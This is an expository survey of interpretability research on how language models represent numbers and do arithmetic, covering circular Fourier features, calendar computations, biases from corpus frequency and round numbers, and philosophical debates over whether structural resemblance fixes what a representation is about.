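*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models use the circles for weekdays and months, which co-occurrence alone can produce. It gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has both circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

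In Llama and Mistral, the researchers moved the starting day or month to a different point on its circle and replaced the rest of that token's hidden state with an average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state. Later layers therefore use the circle to identify the day or month the question names. But the experiment doesn't show that the model adds by moving around the circle, because the model could read the starting day or month from the circle and then add in some other way.

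### Waves in plain addition

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of two numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.7% of new problems correctly. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. The researchers removed either slow waves or fast ones (with periods of about 10 or less) from the outputs of these parts. The table gives the model's accuracy afterwards.

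| Waves removed | From attention only | From feed-forward only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing slow waves from the feed-forward layers made the model's answers wrong by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Removing fast waves from the attention layers made the answers wrong by less than 6. The slow waves evidently supply the answer's approximate size, and the fast waves supply its exact value within that range. GPT-J showed similar waves when given only four worked examples in the prompt, and 93% of its errors were multiples of 10.

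Number embeddings from ordinary training helped a model learn this method. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small on addition from random weights, it reached 54% accuracy, but it reached 100% when they gave it pretrained embeddings and kept them fixed. GPT-2-XL reached 94% from random weights but developed no peaks at short periods. Every answer in these problems was a single token, so the lack of peaks fits Fu and colleagues' finding that addition produces readable residues only when sums are too long for one token.

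Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that models can use such waves to add two numbers, by adding their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. The sum is 504°, or 144° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 4. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 21.6° and 28.8°, which sum to 50.4°, the position of 14. The researchers call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small models.

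The researchers tested sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. To test whether the models use the circles, they took a problem such as 20 + 8 and replaced the hidden state for 20 with one reconstructed from the line and circles for 6. They then measured how much this raised the score for 14 (6 + 8) that the model converts into a probability. In GPT-J's best layer, the score rose by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the real hidden state for 6. Circles without the line gave 6.83, and a polynomial curve with as many terms gave only 3.09. The circles therefore carry most of the information that GPT-J uses to add.

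The evidence that models add the angles is less direct. The same combination of a line and circles also describes GPT-J's hidden state for the answer, which the feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two inputs. They suspect that it uses identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y.

The line and circles also explained multiplication by 1.5 less well. The reconstruction raised the score by 5.16 on this task, while a general-purpose summary of the hidden state with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.65. Models may use additional structure for operations other than addition.

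### Six months after August

Calendar questions, such as which month comes six months after August, can show which of the two kinds of geometry a model uses. On a circle of months, August is at 240° and six months is half a turn, so the sum is 420°, or 60° after subtracting a full turn, which is February. A model could instead compute 6 + 8 = 14, a number the circular method never involves, and then convert 14 to February. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the 14 and converts it, even though it represents months on a circle.

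The model's errors already suggested that it wasn't moving around a circle. With intervals of up to two full cycles, it correctly answered 65.3% of questions about months, 71.4% about weekdays and 70.8% about hours. For months, it was always right when the starting month's number and the interval added up to 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. If it were moving around a circle, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January.

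To find where the calculation happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method looks for a small set of directions, or subspace, that carries one piece of information, such as the starting month. Researchers test a subspace by copying its contents from one prompt to another. If the subspace carries the starting month, copying its contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October.

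With subspaces of only 8 dimensions out of 4,096, the swap worked for 93.4% of new pairs for the starting month and 97.5% for the interval. Both subspaces were at the prompt's last token, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. Just after that part, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while a subspace for the answer could be swapped with 85.2% success. Layer 18 therefore seems to combine the two inputs. The researchers found that the same layer was involved in calculations with weekdays, hours and plain sums, although the two inputs to a plain sum were harder to separate, with success rates of 62% and 64%.

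Probes could find the month circle at the month's own token in every part of the model. But at the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs.

### Swapping sums and months

A search for directions that produce a particular effect may find some that the model doesn't normally use that way. Transfer between tasks is stronger evidence, because Feucht and colleagues had searched for the subspaces in each task separately. When they copied the state for "6 + 8 =" into a month question, the model tended to answer February. Such transfers worked at least 40% of the time for all three calendar tasks. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

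When the researchers copied the state in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a plain addition problem, the model tended to output the intermediate sum, 14. Such transfers never made the model output a month. They gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting outputs that were 100 too high, such as 114.

The sums 9 and 21 both lead to September, so they share a point on a circle of months. But when the researchers copied states for these sums into addition problems, the model output different numbers. The layer 18 states for the two sums therefore differ in a way that a circle of months can't represent.

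The model often had the right sum even when it gave the wrong month. For example, "twenty months after October" should give 10 + 20 = 30, which converts to June. For month questions the model had answered incorrectly, copying its state into an addition problem revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. Many of the errors therefore come from converting the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues didn't study how this conversion works. Llama does poorly when asked directly for the remainder of a sum after division by 12, so it may have learned separate pairings, such as 14 with February, instead of a general rule. Its accuracy fell from 68.1% for sums between one and two cycles to 30.8% for sums between two and three, which would fit separate pairings if Llama learned those for larger sums less well.

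### Steering and the shared neurons

Next, the researchers trained probes on plain addition problems to read the waves that represent the sum. The clearest waves had periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The researchers used the probes' directions to change the sum in calendar questions. In "four months after March", for example, changing the waves for 7 into those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the probability moved to the intended answer in questions about months, weekdays and hours.

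This steering worked only when the researchers made the waves ten times their normal size. Even then, it worked for most target months with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". The waves affect the answer, but later layers probably also use other information about the sum.

The feed-forward part of a layer has thousands of neurons, and each adds its own fixed direction to the hidden state with a strength that depends on the input. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 feed-forward neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's total, whose directions lie largely within the subspace for the answer to plain sums. All the neurons that met the same standard for calendar questions were among these 28, except for one in the hours task. The table gives the model's accuracy when the researchers switched off either these 28 neurons or all the layer's other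 feed-forward neurons. The calendar questions in the table cover intervals of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unaltered model | Only the 28 neurons on | The 28 neurons off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For "four hours after 18:00", the combined output of the period-5 group points to the position of 22 on a circle with that period, and the other groups do the same on their own circles. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons for odd and even, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours.

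In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read the starting hour and the interval separately and multiply the two readings. Adding angles requires products of this kind, so these neurons may perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J.

### What the calendar circles still do

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found that the weekday circle in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, a late layer, affects the model's output. When they shifted hidden states along the circle, the model's answers moved through the days in order, whereas when they shifted the states in a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent.

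Gupta and colleagues used the same questions but shifted the weekday's own token in layer 2. The answers then stayed nearly constant around each weekday and changed quickly in between. They conclude that the smooth change in layer 28 depends on how close that layer is to the output. Their result also fits a model that uses the circle to identify a day and then calculates in some other way.

The model thus uses the calendar circle to identify the starting day or month and to help organise the answer, but it does the addition on circles with decimal periods. These periods can't come from the wording of the month questions, because "six", "August" and "February" contain no digits. Decimal notation explains why the model uses periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but the model reaches February because 6 + 8 is 14. This combination of notation and arithmetic matters for theories on which a system represents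 a structure only if it uses its correspondence with that structure.

### What one model and small sums can't show

All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a point on each of these circles. This may be why the model sometimes output 114 after a transfer. The circles alone support addition on a loop of 100 numbers, so the model needs other information to tell 14 from 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that it doesn't represent the hundreds in calendar questions because the sums are always small.

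Small sums can't show whether a model has learned addition in general. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) relates this to an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined an operation, "quus", that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 but otherwise always gives 5. Sums of numbers below 57 fit both operations. The models tested in the paper added almost perfectly up to the number lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers.

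Long sums also require carrying, which a model can avoid when it adds numbers that are single tokens. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on long additions, mostly because they misaligned the digits or carried incorrectly. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that noise in the carry signal increases with the number of digits and terms. A mechanism for small sums may be only part of how a model handles longer ones.

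The calendar experiments also cover only one model and only forward addition, so they don't test questions such as "four months before July" or how many months separate July from September. The weekday results are harder to interpret, because the transfers worked as if Monday were 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues are confident that the shared neurons matter for weekdays, but they don't know how the model numbers the days.

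There is some evidence that other models use the same circuits for different kinds of numbers. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) cites work that found a common circuit for digits and Spanish number words. But models may add in different ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model that reads numbers digit by digit, such as Gemma 2 9B, needs a further procedure to combine the digits.

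## Do models' errors and number choices follow arithmetic or the corpus?

If a model processes numbers according to text statistics, its mistakes should lean towards numerals that are common in text, and so should its choices when any number would do. Arithmetic gives no reason for either tendency, such as a wrong digit in a product being 1 more often than 7.

A bias towards common numerals could also arise in two ways that would reveal little about number geometry. A model may learn common numbers better because it sees them more often in training, however it represents them. Or its earlier layers may compute the quantity correctly, and its last layers may then skew the choice of next token towards common numerals. Late errors do occur in Llama-3.1-8B, which often computed the right sum for a calendar question but still named the wrong month.

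### Accuracy on frequent numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, whose training corpus, the Pile, is public. They gave the model a few solved examples, asked it to multiply or add two numbers, the first below 100 and the second from 1 to 50, and counted how often the first number occurs in the Pile. They define the performance gap as accuracy on the most frequent tenth of these first numbers minus accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

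With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on problems with the most frequent numbers than on those with the least frequent, so it must have solved at least 77.6% of the first group and at most 22.4% of the second. For addition, its overall accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the Pile.

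The most frequent numbers are mostly small, however, and small numbers are easier to multiply, so arithmetic difficulty would also produce a gap. Comparing neighbouring numbers is fairer, and GPT-J's accuracy was over 20 points higher for multiples of 24 than for multiples of 23. But 24 also has more small divisors, which may make its multiples easier to work out. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that they may have missed other differences between frequent and rare numbers.

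In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on a family of models trained on the same text in the same order. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, for multiplication with four examples in the prompt.

| Training steps | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
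| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The small models have small gaps in accuracy between frequent and rare numbers because they get few products right. The larger models improved mainly on the frequent numbers. The gap can't keep growing with accuracy, since a model that gets every product right has no gap. GPT-J was almost always right when converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero. With eight examples, it was right 99.6% of the time with no gap on that task, but only 45.4% of the time with a gap of 55 points when converting years to months.

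### Unfamiliar number bases

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked models to add two-digit numbers in five bases. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent. For the last row, the model had to give the number that follows a given one, to check that it understood the base.

| Task | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
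| Addition, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, after 16 examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

A model that adds on circles with decimal periods would add poorly in every other base, however common that base was in its training text, so the drop outside base 10 isn't by itself evidence of text statistics. The differences among the other four bases are more informative. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to 10, but bases 8 and 16 are more common in text because programmers use them. In direct addition, GPT-4 and the three other models that Wu and colleagues tested all did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. This could be because their training text contained more sums in bases 8 and 16, which gave them more chances to learn how to add in those bases.

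Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. Even GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when it was given 16 examples. The alignment and carrying mistakes that newer models make in long additions are not obviously related to how common a numeral is.

### Small digits in wrong answers

Accuracy shows where a model fails but not what it writes instead, which Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) examined in *Benford's Curse*. They first counted digits in the 22.4-terabyte text collection used to train the OLMo 2 models and found that smaller digits appear more often, roughly as Benford's law predicts.

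They then put together seven kinds of problem: addition or subtraction, multiplication, division, evaluating a function, finding the nearest whole-number root, solving a linear equation, and continuing a sequence. Each kind had over 1,000 examples, chosen so that all ten digits were equally common in the correct answers. An unbiased model would therefore write each digit about 10% of the time. Six open models all wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up over 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were scarce.

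For each wrong answer, the researchers also recorded the first digit that differed from the correct one. In Mistral-7B, these wrong digits were skewed even more strongly towards small values and came close to Benford's law, under which 1 appears about 30% of the time.

Better learning of common digits can't explain such a strong bias toward 1. Suppose a model makes more errors on large digits but, when it errs, picks at random among the nine other digits. Then 1 can make up at most a ninth of the wrong digits, or 11%, whatever the correct digits are (12.5% in first position, where 0 is impossible). A share near 30% requires the errors themselves to be biased toward 1.

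A model can have that preference and still represent quantity accurately. Suppose its calculation supports 3 and 8 equally as the first digit of an answer. Under Benford's law, 12.5% of numbers begin with 3 and 5.1% with 8. A model that took these frequencies into account would give 3 a probability of 71%. Training on next-token prediction rewards this kind of guess, so we should expect it from any model that is unsure of an answer.

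The preference also seems to arise in the later layers. Shao and colleagues converted hidden states from different layers into predictions, as if each layer were the last. When 1, 3 and 6 were equally probable at some intermediate layer, the probability of 1 rose fastest in the layers after it. In the later layers, digit preferences followed the output of the feed-forward parts much more closely than that of the attention parts.

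The researchers next scored how strongly each feed-forward neuron favours a given digit. They read the neuron's output as a prediction over the whole vocabulary, ranked all the tokens, and divided the sum of the ten digits' ranks by that digit's rank. Each digit's total score across all neurons had a correlation of 0.949 with its frequency in the corpus.

Finally, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured 1, but only while the model was writing digits. On the root problems, the share of 1s in Mistral-7B's output fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. Across four models and four kinds of problem, the intervention corrected between 0.18% and 5.05% of all answers. Overall accuracy changed by only −1.4 to +1.3 points, because the intervention also made some right answers wrong. On the root problems, for instance, it corrected 4.96% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points,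 so about 5.8% of answers must have gone from right to wrong.

The neurons clearly affect how often a model writes 1. It is less certain how much they contribute to errors, since almost any disturbance will turn some wrong answers into right ones. The experiment also doesn't show that the corpus caused the preference. Shao and colleagues say that showing this would require changing the training data. They also couldn't analyse OLMo's wrong digits, even though OLMo was the model whose corpus they had measured, because its tokens can contain several digits.

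### Round numbers in investment advice

Some tasks have no single correct number. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 advise 1,000 invented clients on how to divide their money among 20 investment products. The percentages had to add up to 100, but the prompt did not require round figures.

One whole number in five is a multiple of 5. Ross and Lo measure the excess over this with a bias index,

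b = (p₅ − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20),

where p₅ is the share of the model's percentages that are multiples of 5. The index is 0 if multiples of 5 are no more common than chance and 1 if the model uses nothing else. It was 1.00 for GPT-4o and between 0.87 and 0.96 for the GPT-5.4 models. When the models had to search the web first, it fell only to 0.95 for GPT-4o, but to between 0.54 and 0.61 for the others.

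Ross and Lo conclude that the preference for round numbers is deeply ingrained. It is also reasonable, since nobody can justify putting 23% rather than 25% into bonds, and human writers round approximate quantities too. The preference drops after a web search, which suggests that it depends heavily on context. A fixed arrangement of number vectors wouldn't explain that on its own.

### Picking a number at random

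A request for a random number removes any reason to round. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open models with up to 8 billion parameters for a random integer between 1 and N, with N ranging from 5 to 100. Instead of collecting thousands of answers, Ansari calculated the probability of each one from the model's own output. For a number n, this is

P(n) = Σ P(tokens of n) · P(stop after n),

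summed over two spellings of n, with and without a space in front. Without the second factor, the probability of 1 would include answers such as 17 that begin with the same digit.

The study compared 15 base models, trained only to predict the next token, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which were trained further to follow requests. The table gives typical results for N = 100 across all usable base and tuned models. A value of 1 means that a group of numbers received the share it would get if every number were equally likely.

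| Numbers | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 100 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Multiples of 10 from 10 to 90 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | 1.10 | 0.16 |

The base models' choices don't follow the overall frequencies of numbers in text. If they did, and those frequencies fell as 1/n², the models would choose 1 about 61% of the time. But they chose 1 about a third as often as, on average, they chose each number between the two ends of the range. They also chose multiples of 10 no more often than uniform random choice would, although people write these numbers far more often than their neighbours.

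Text statistics in a broader sense could still explain this. A base model predicts what follows a request for a random number, and the numbers that follow such requests may be quite different from those in a price list. The base models' prompt also contained two solved examples, with the answers 4 and 9, which may have encouraged varied choices.

Tuned models avoid round numbers, whereas choosing by overall frequency would favour them. Base models lack this bias, so it can't come from the pretraining corpus alone. Tuning also made the choices less even in all 15 pairs of base and tuned models. For numbers up to 30, Gemma 3 4B went from a fairly even spread to choosing 17 with a probability of 0.9996. The most likely number varied between tuned models, and the base version's favourite was a poor predictor of it.

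Tuned models may have picked up human habits from their tuning data. Ansari cites the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who found that 28.4% of 1,770 people asked for a digit chose 7, and suggested that people avoid the ends of the range because those digits don't look spontaneous. Tuned models also avoid the ends, and most favour 7 when choosing between 1 and 10, but most base models favour 7 too. Kubovy and Psotka's explanation also doesn't predict that round numbers should be rare. Ansari couldn't check where this bias came from because the tuning data aren't public.

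Instruction-tuned models avoid round numbers in one task, while the GPT models strongly favour them in another. The two studies used different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But a single preference built into the number vectors would lead models to favour round numbers in both tasks or avoid them in both.

### Changing a choice with one neuron

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, searched the last quarter of Qwen3-4B's layers for neurons that affect its choice of number and selected one in layer 29. They then asked the model for a number between 1 and 40 in 16 new wordings. Switching off the neuron raised the share of answers that were 17 from 2% to 77%. Switching off any one of 100 random neurons raised the probability of 17 by no more than 0.003.

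In another test, Huang and Liu increased the neuron's activity just before the answer but not during it. This changed the answer from 17 to 15. Both answers begin with 1, so the effect had to last until the model wrote the second digit. They traced part of the effect through values that the model had stored before the answer and that a later attention layer read.

The neuron had little effect on simple arithmetic, copying and comparison problems, although it noticeably affected a few sums in a larger test. A late part of the model can therefore change a free choice of number while leaving most calculations intact. Earlier layers may also contribute, since the search didn't cover them. Huang and Liu don't determine how training produced the preference.

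Each of the results on errors and choices has at least one of two alternative explanations. The first is that models learn common numbers better, which could account for GPT-J's and Pythia's accuracy gaps and for GPT-4's scores in different bases. It can't account for the surplus of 1s among wrong digits or for preferences where no answer is wrong, but these could arise in the last layers. The clearest link between errors and number geometry is still Kadlčík and colleagues' experiment, in which moving four misplaced embeddings towards the wave pattern reduced a model's addition errors. They didn't show that the embeddings were misplaced because of how often people write those numbers.

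## Why can resemblance alone not decide what is represented?

Even if researchers knew exactly how well the geometry of a model's number representations matched arithmetic, decimal notation and text statistics, they would still need a reason to say that the model represents one of these structures and not another that also matches. Perhaps resemblance itself is the reason, as a street map of Chicago seems to be about Chicago because its lines are arranged like the city's streets.

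Theories that explain representation by structural correspondence are popular. Artiga cites ten defences of the view and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's remark that there is "an emerging consensus" in its favour. But the theories differ in how much they rely on resemblance to determine what is represented.

### Stand-ins, contents and targets

The philosopher Chris Swoyer argued in 1991 that shared structure matters because it lets us reason about a stand-in and apply the conclusion to the thing it stands for. A traveller can find the distance between two towns by measuring a map with a ruler instead of pacing out the road. Similarly, a model could find the last digit of 6 + 8 by adding two angles on a circle with period 10 and reading off the position of 4.

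From that position on the circle, we can infer both the remainder when 6 + 8 is divided by ten and the last character of the numeral for the sum. Swoyer's account explains why it is useful that the circle matches both arithmetic and numerals, but not which of these two facts the position represents.

One of Swoyer's own examples, the reduction of the natural numbers to sets, has the same feature. Ernst Zermelo built each number after zero as the set containing only the previous number, while John von Neumann built it as the set of all smaller numbers. Both sequences match the natural numbers exactly, so arithmetic structure doesn't determine which sets the numbers are, if they are sets at all.

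Millikan (2021) explains in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* that, for the philosopher Robert Cummins, a representation represents everything it is isomorphic to, and represents each of these things equally. A perfect circle of ten points would therefore represent the ten digits, the ten remainders and the stops on a ten-stop circular bus route.

*Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (Cummins, 1996) explains error by separating a representation's content from its target, which is what a particular use of it is supposed to represent. In Cummins's example, a chess program considers a series of moves and needs a description of the position they lead to. It instead describes a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects one of the moves. The description fits the stalemate perfectly and is an error only because the program needed a description of the position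 the moves lead to.

In Cummins's theory, a representation's target depends on the function of the mechanism that produces it. A chess program might have a variable for the current position, and whatever the program stores there has the current position as its target. The same description could be correct in that variable and wrong in another.

A number state in a language model could have arithmetical, notational and textual contents at once. Suppose a model working on 6 + 8 produces a state that matches 15. If the target is the sum, the state is an error. If the target is the number that people most often write in that context, the state may be correct. Cummins argues that a representation's content can't determine its target, because then the two would always match and error would be impossible. On his theory, resemblance determines what a state could be used to represent, but not what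 it is supposed to represent.

Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, points out that Cummins mainly discusses cases in which two structures match under several pairings. In Cummins's example, a slit in a card steers a toy car through a maze. If the card is upside down, left turns in the slit correspond to right turns in the maze. This pairing and the normal one are both isomorphisms, but only the normal one gets the car through. A circle of ten evenly spaced points has the same ambiguity, because we can rotate or reflect it in 20 ways without changing the distance between any two points.

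This ambiguity is less of a problem for language models, because each embedding belongs to a known token. But knowing that a vector belongs to the token "7" doesn't settle whether it represents the character, the number or the way people use the character. Johnson considers it a more serious problem when one internal structure matches several outside structures, as it does here. Cummins replies to the car example that extra contents do no harm as long as the target is among them. That is reasonable if we already know the target, but for number geometry we are still trying to find it.

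Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie base content on structural correspondence, which they call second-order resemblance, of the kind found in the thermostat's metal strip. Millikan's example is the honeybee dance, which shows other bees where to find nectar. Rotating the dance changes the direction it indicates, although no single dance looks like a direction. Similarly, what matters about the vector for 7 is its position among the other vectors, and it need not resemble seven of anything.

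Second-order resemblance can be weaker than isomorphism. The weaker standard suits number vectors, which rarely match any candidate exactly, but it also admits more candidates. The compressed number line, for example, fits all three. O'Brien argues that content has to depend on resemblance if we are to explain why content affects behaviour. But as Williams notes, O'Brien and Opie don't rely on resemblance alone and also appeal to how the system interprets the representation.

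### Newman's objection

A more basic difficulty is that resemblance is easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman made this point against Bertrand Russell, who had argued in 1927 that we can know only the structure of the parts of the physical world we don't perceive.

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, counts two sets as having the same structure when they are isomorphic. For example, suppose that A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, and D knows A, and that no other pair know each other. Four dots on a circle, with lines joining the neighbours, have the same structure as this group.

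The group has this structure only with respect to acquaintance, and may have a different one with respect to height or age. Newman objected that any set of things has every structure its size allows, under some relation or other. So if we are told only that the world has a certain structure under some unspecified relation, we learn only how many things it must contain.

The objection applies equally to vectors. The embeddings of ten unrelated words, such as "lamp" and "river", can be paired with the digits 0 to 9 in any order. If we call one embedding the successor of another when its digit comes next, with 0 following 9, the ten embeddings match the cycle of last digits exactly. The 3,628,800 possible pairings produce 362,880 different successor relations, all with the right structure. If a match under some relation were enough for representation, any ten things, including ten pebbles, would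 represent the last digits.

Millikan raises a similar objection to Cummins. A physical map has indefinitely many parts and relations that we could compare with a city. Under a suitable reading, the chess program's description could stand for any position on the board. Cummins therefore needs something to determine which reading counts, and Millikan thinks this must be the way the system is designed to read its representations.

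### Natural relations

The obvious reply to Newman is that the successor relation among "lamp", "river" and the rest is artificial. We defined it by listing the pairs it relates, but a real resemblance should involve relations that exist independently of such a list.

Newman considered this reply and thought it failed. Suppose we name four events a, α, β and γ, and want a relation that links the first to each of the others but links no other pair. We could list the three pairs, but we can also define the relation as linking events whose names come from different alphabets. That relation is trivial, but it isn't just a list. Excluding it requires separating important relations from trivial ones, and Newman saw no way to do so when all we know about the events is their structure.

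Researchers who study language models are better placed than Russell because they can examine the relations on both sides. Distances and angles between vectors can affect a model's later processing, while an arbitrary pairing of words with digits can't. Williams uses an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a person's neurons differ slightly in colour. We might find a pattern in the environment that matches these differences, but they would hardly represent it, since the brain's processing almost certainly doesn't depend on the colours. In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea asks whether isomorphisms explain anything and considers limiting them to maps that preserve natural relations.

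Such a limit excludes the pebbles and the shuffled words, but not the candidates that matter here. Being larger than another number, having the same last digit and appearing near the same words are all ordinary relations, describable without a list of pairs. Order also explains why 791 is a better substitute for 785 than 685 is, decimal place explains when an addition needs a carry, and co-occurrence explains what a model could learn from its training text.

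Sometimes one description of a pattern is more natural than another. If a model places 100 nearer to 900 than to 99, the pattern is more naturally described in terms of numerals than numerical values. But when a model arranges numbers in a circle by their last digit, describing the circle in terms of remainders mod 10 is just as natural as describing it in terms of digits.

Counting only relations that have causally influenced the model would favour text, since numerals shaped the model's weights during training and most philosophers think that numbers don't cause anything. But by that rule no system would represent arithmetic, including pocket calculators and mathematicians, regardless of what they can do. The rule would also make causal history, rather than resemblance, decide what is represented.

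### From model to text to arithmetic

The candidates are also hard to separate because they resemble each other. Exact isomorphism is transitive. If an isomorphism f maps each of a model's vectors v to an item in the text, and an isomorphism g maps each of those items to a number, then the mapping from v directly to g(f(v)) is also an isomorphism.

The last digit is an example. Each final character corresponds to one remainder mod 10, so if ten points on a circle exactly match the cycle of final characters, they also match the cycle of remainders. No measurement of the circle could therefore favour one match over the other.

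The school method of adding numerals column by column, with carrying, corresponds step for step to adding numbers. A model that mirrored the whole system of numerals under this method would therefore also mirror the natural numbers under addition. If isomorphism alone determined content, the model would represent both the numerals and the numbers.

Text statistics match arithmetic only approximately, and approximate resemblance need not pass along a chain. If r_MT is the correlation between model and text, and r_TA the correlation between text and arithmetic, then the correlation r_MA between model and arithmetic can lie anywhere in the range

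r_MT·r_TA ± √[(1 − r_MT²)(1 − r_TA²)].

| Model and text | Text and arithmetic | Lowest possible for model and arithmetic | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

We can see where the range comes from by splitting each set of values into a part that follows the text and a remainder. If all the values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and both known correlations are 0.9, then

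M = 0.9T + 0.44E and A = 0.9T + 0.44F,

where E and F are the parts of the model's values and the arithmetic values that are uncorrelated with the text. The correlation between M and A is 0.81 plus 0.19 times the correlation between E and F. It is therefore 1 if the two remainders are identical, 0.81 if they are unrelated, and 0.62 if they are exactly opposite.

The middle value is a useful baseline because a model that followed the text, with only random deviations, would still have a correlation of 0.81 with arithmetic. A correlation of that size is therefore not strong evidence for arithmetic. Stronger evidence would be that the model also follows arithmetic where arithmetic and text differ, which researchers can test with partial correlations.

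These figures are realistic. In Pajot and colleagues' English data, the correlation between a number's logarithm and its log frequency is about 0.91, ignoring the minus sign. If positions along some direction in a model have a correlation of 0.9 with log frequency, again ignoring the sign, their correlation with the numbers' logarithms could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.00.

### Does the closest match win?

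Perhaps the model represents whichever structure most resembles its number geometry. This rule would normally give each geometry a single content, and researchers could apply it by comparing how well the candidate structures fit.

But the result depends on how they measure distance. For example, three invented two-dimensional vectors could represent 10 as (1, 1), 11 as (1, 2) and 100 as (3, 3). The table compares the straight-line distances between these vectors with their cosine distances, which ignore the vectors' lengths.

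| Pair | Difference in value | Straight-line distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 11 and 100 | 89 | 2.24 | 0.05 |
| 10 and 100 | 90 | 2.83 | 0.00 |

The straight-line distances rank the pairs in the same order as their differences in value. The cosine distances place the two round numbers close together and 11 farther away, which fits notation or text statistics better. Both measures are common in research on language models, and the vectors are the same in each case.

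The result also depends on the range of numbers tested. From 1 to 9, every numeral is one substitution away from every other, so edit distance can't explain any differences among the vectors, and numerical value will almost automatically fit better. GPT-J's number line fits value up to 99 but breaks at 100, which fits notation, and a test that stops at 99 would miss the break.

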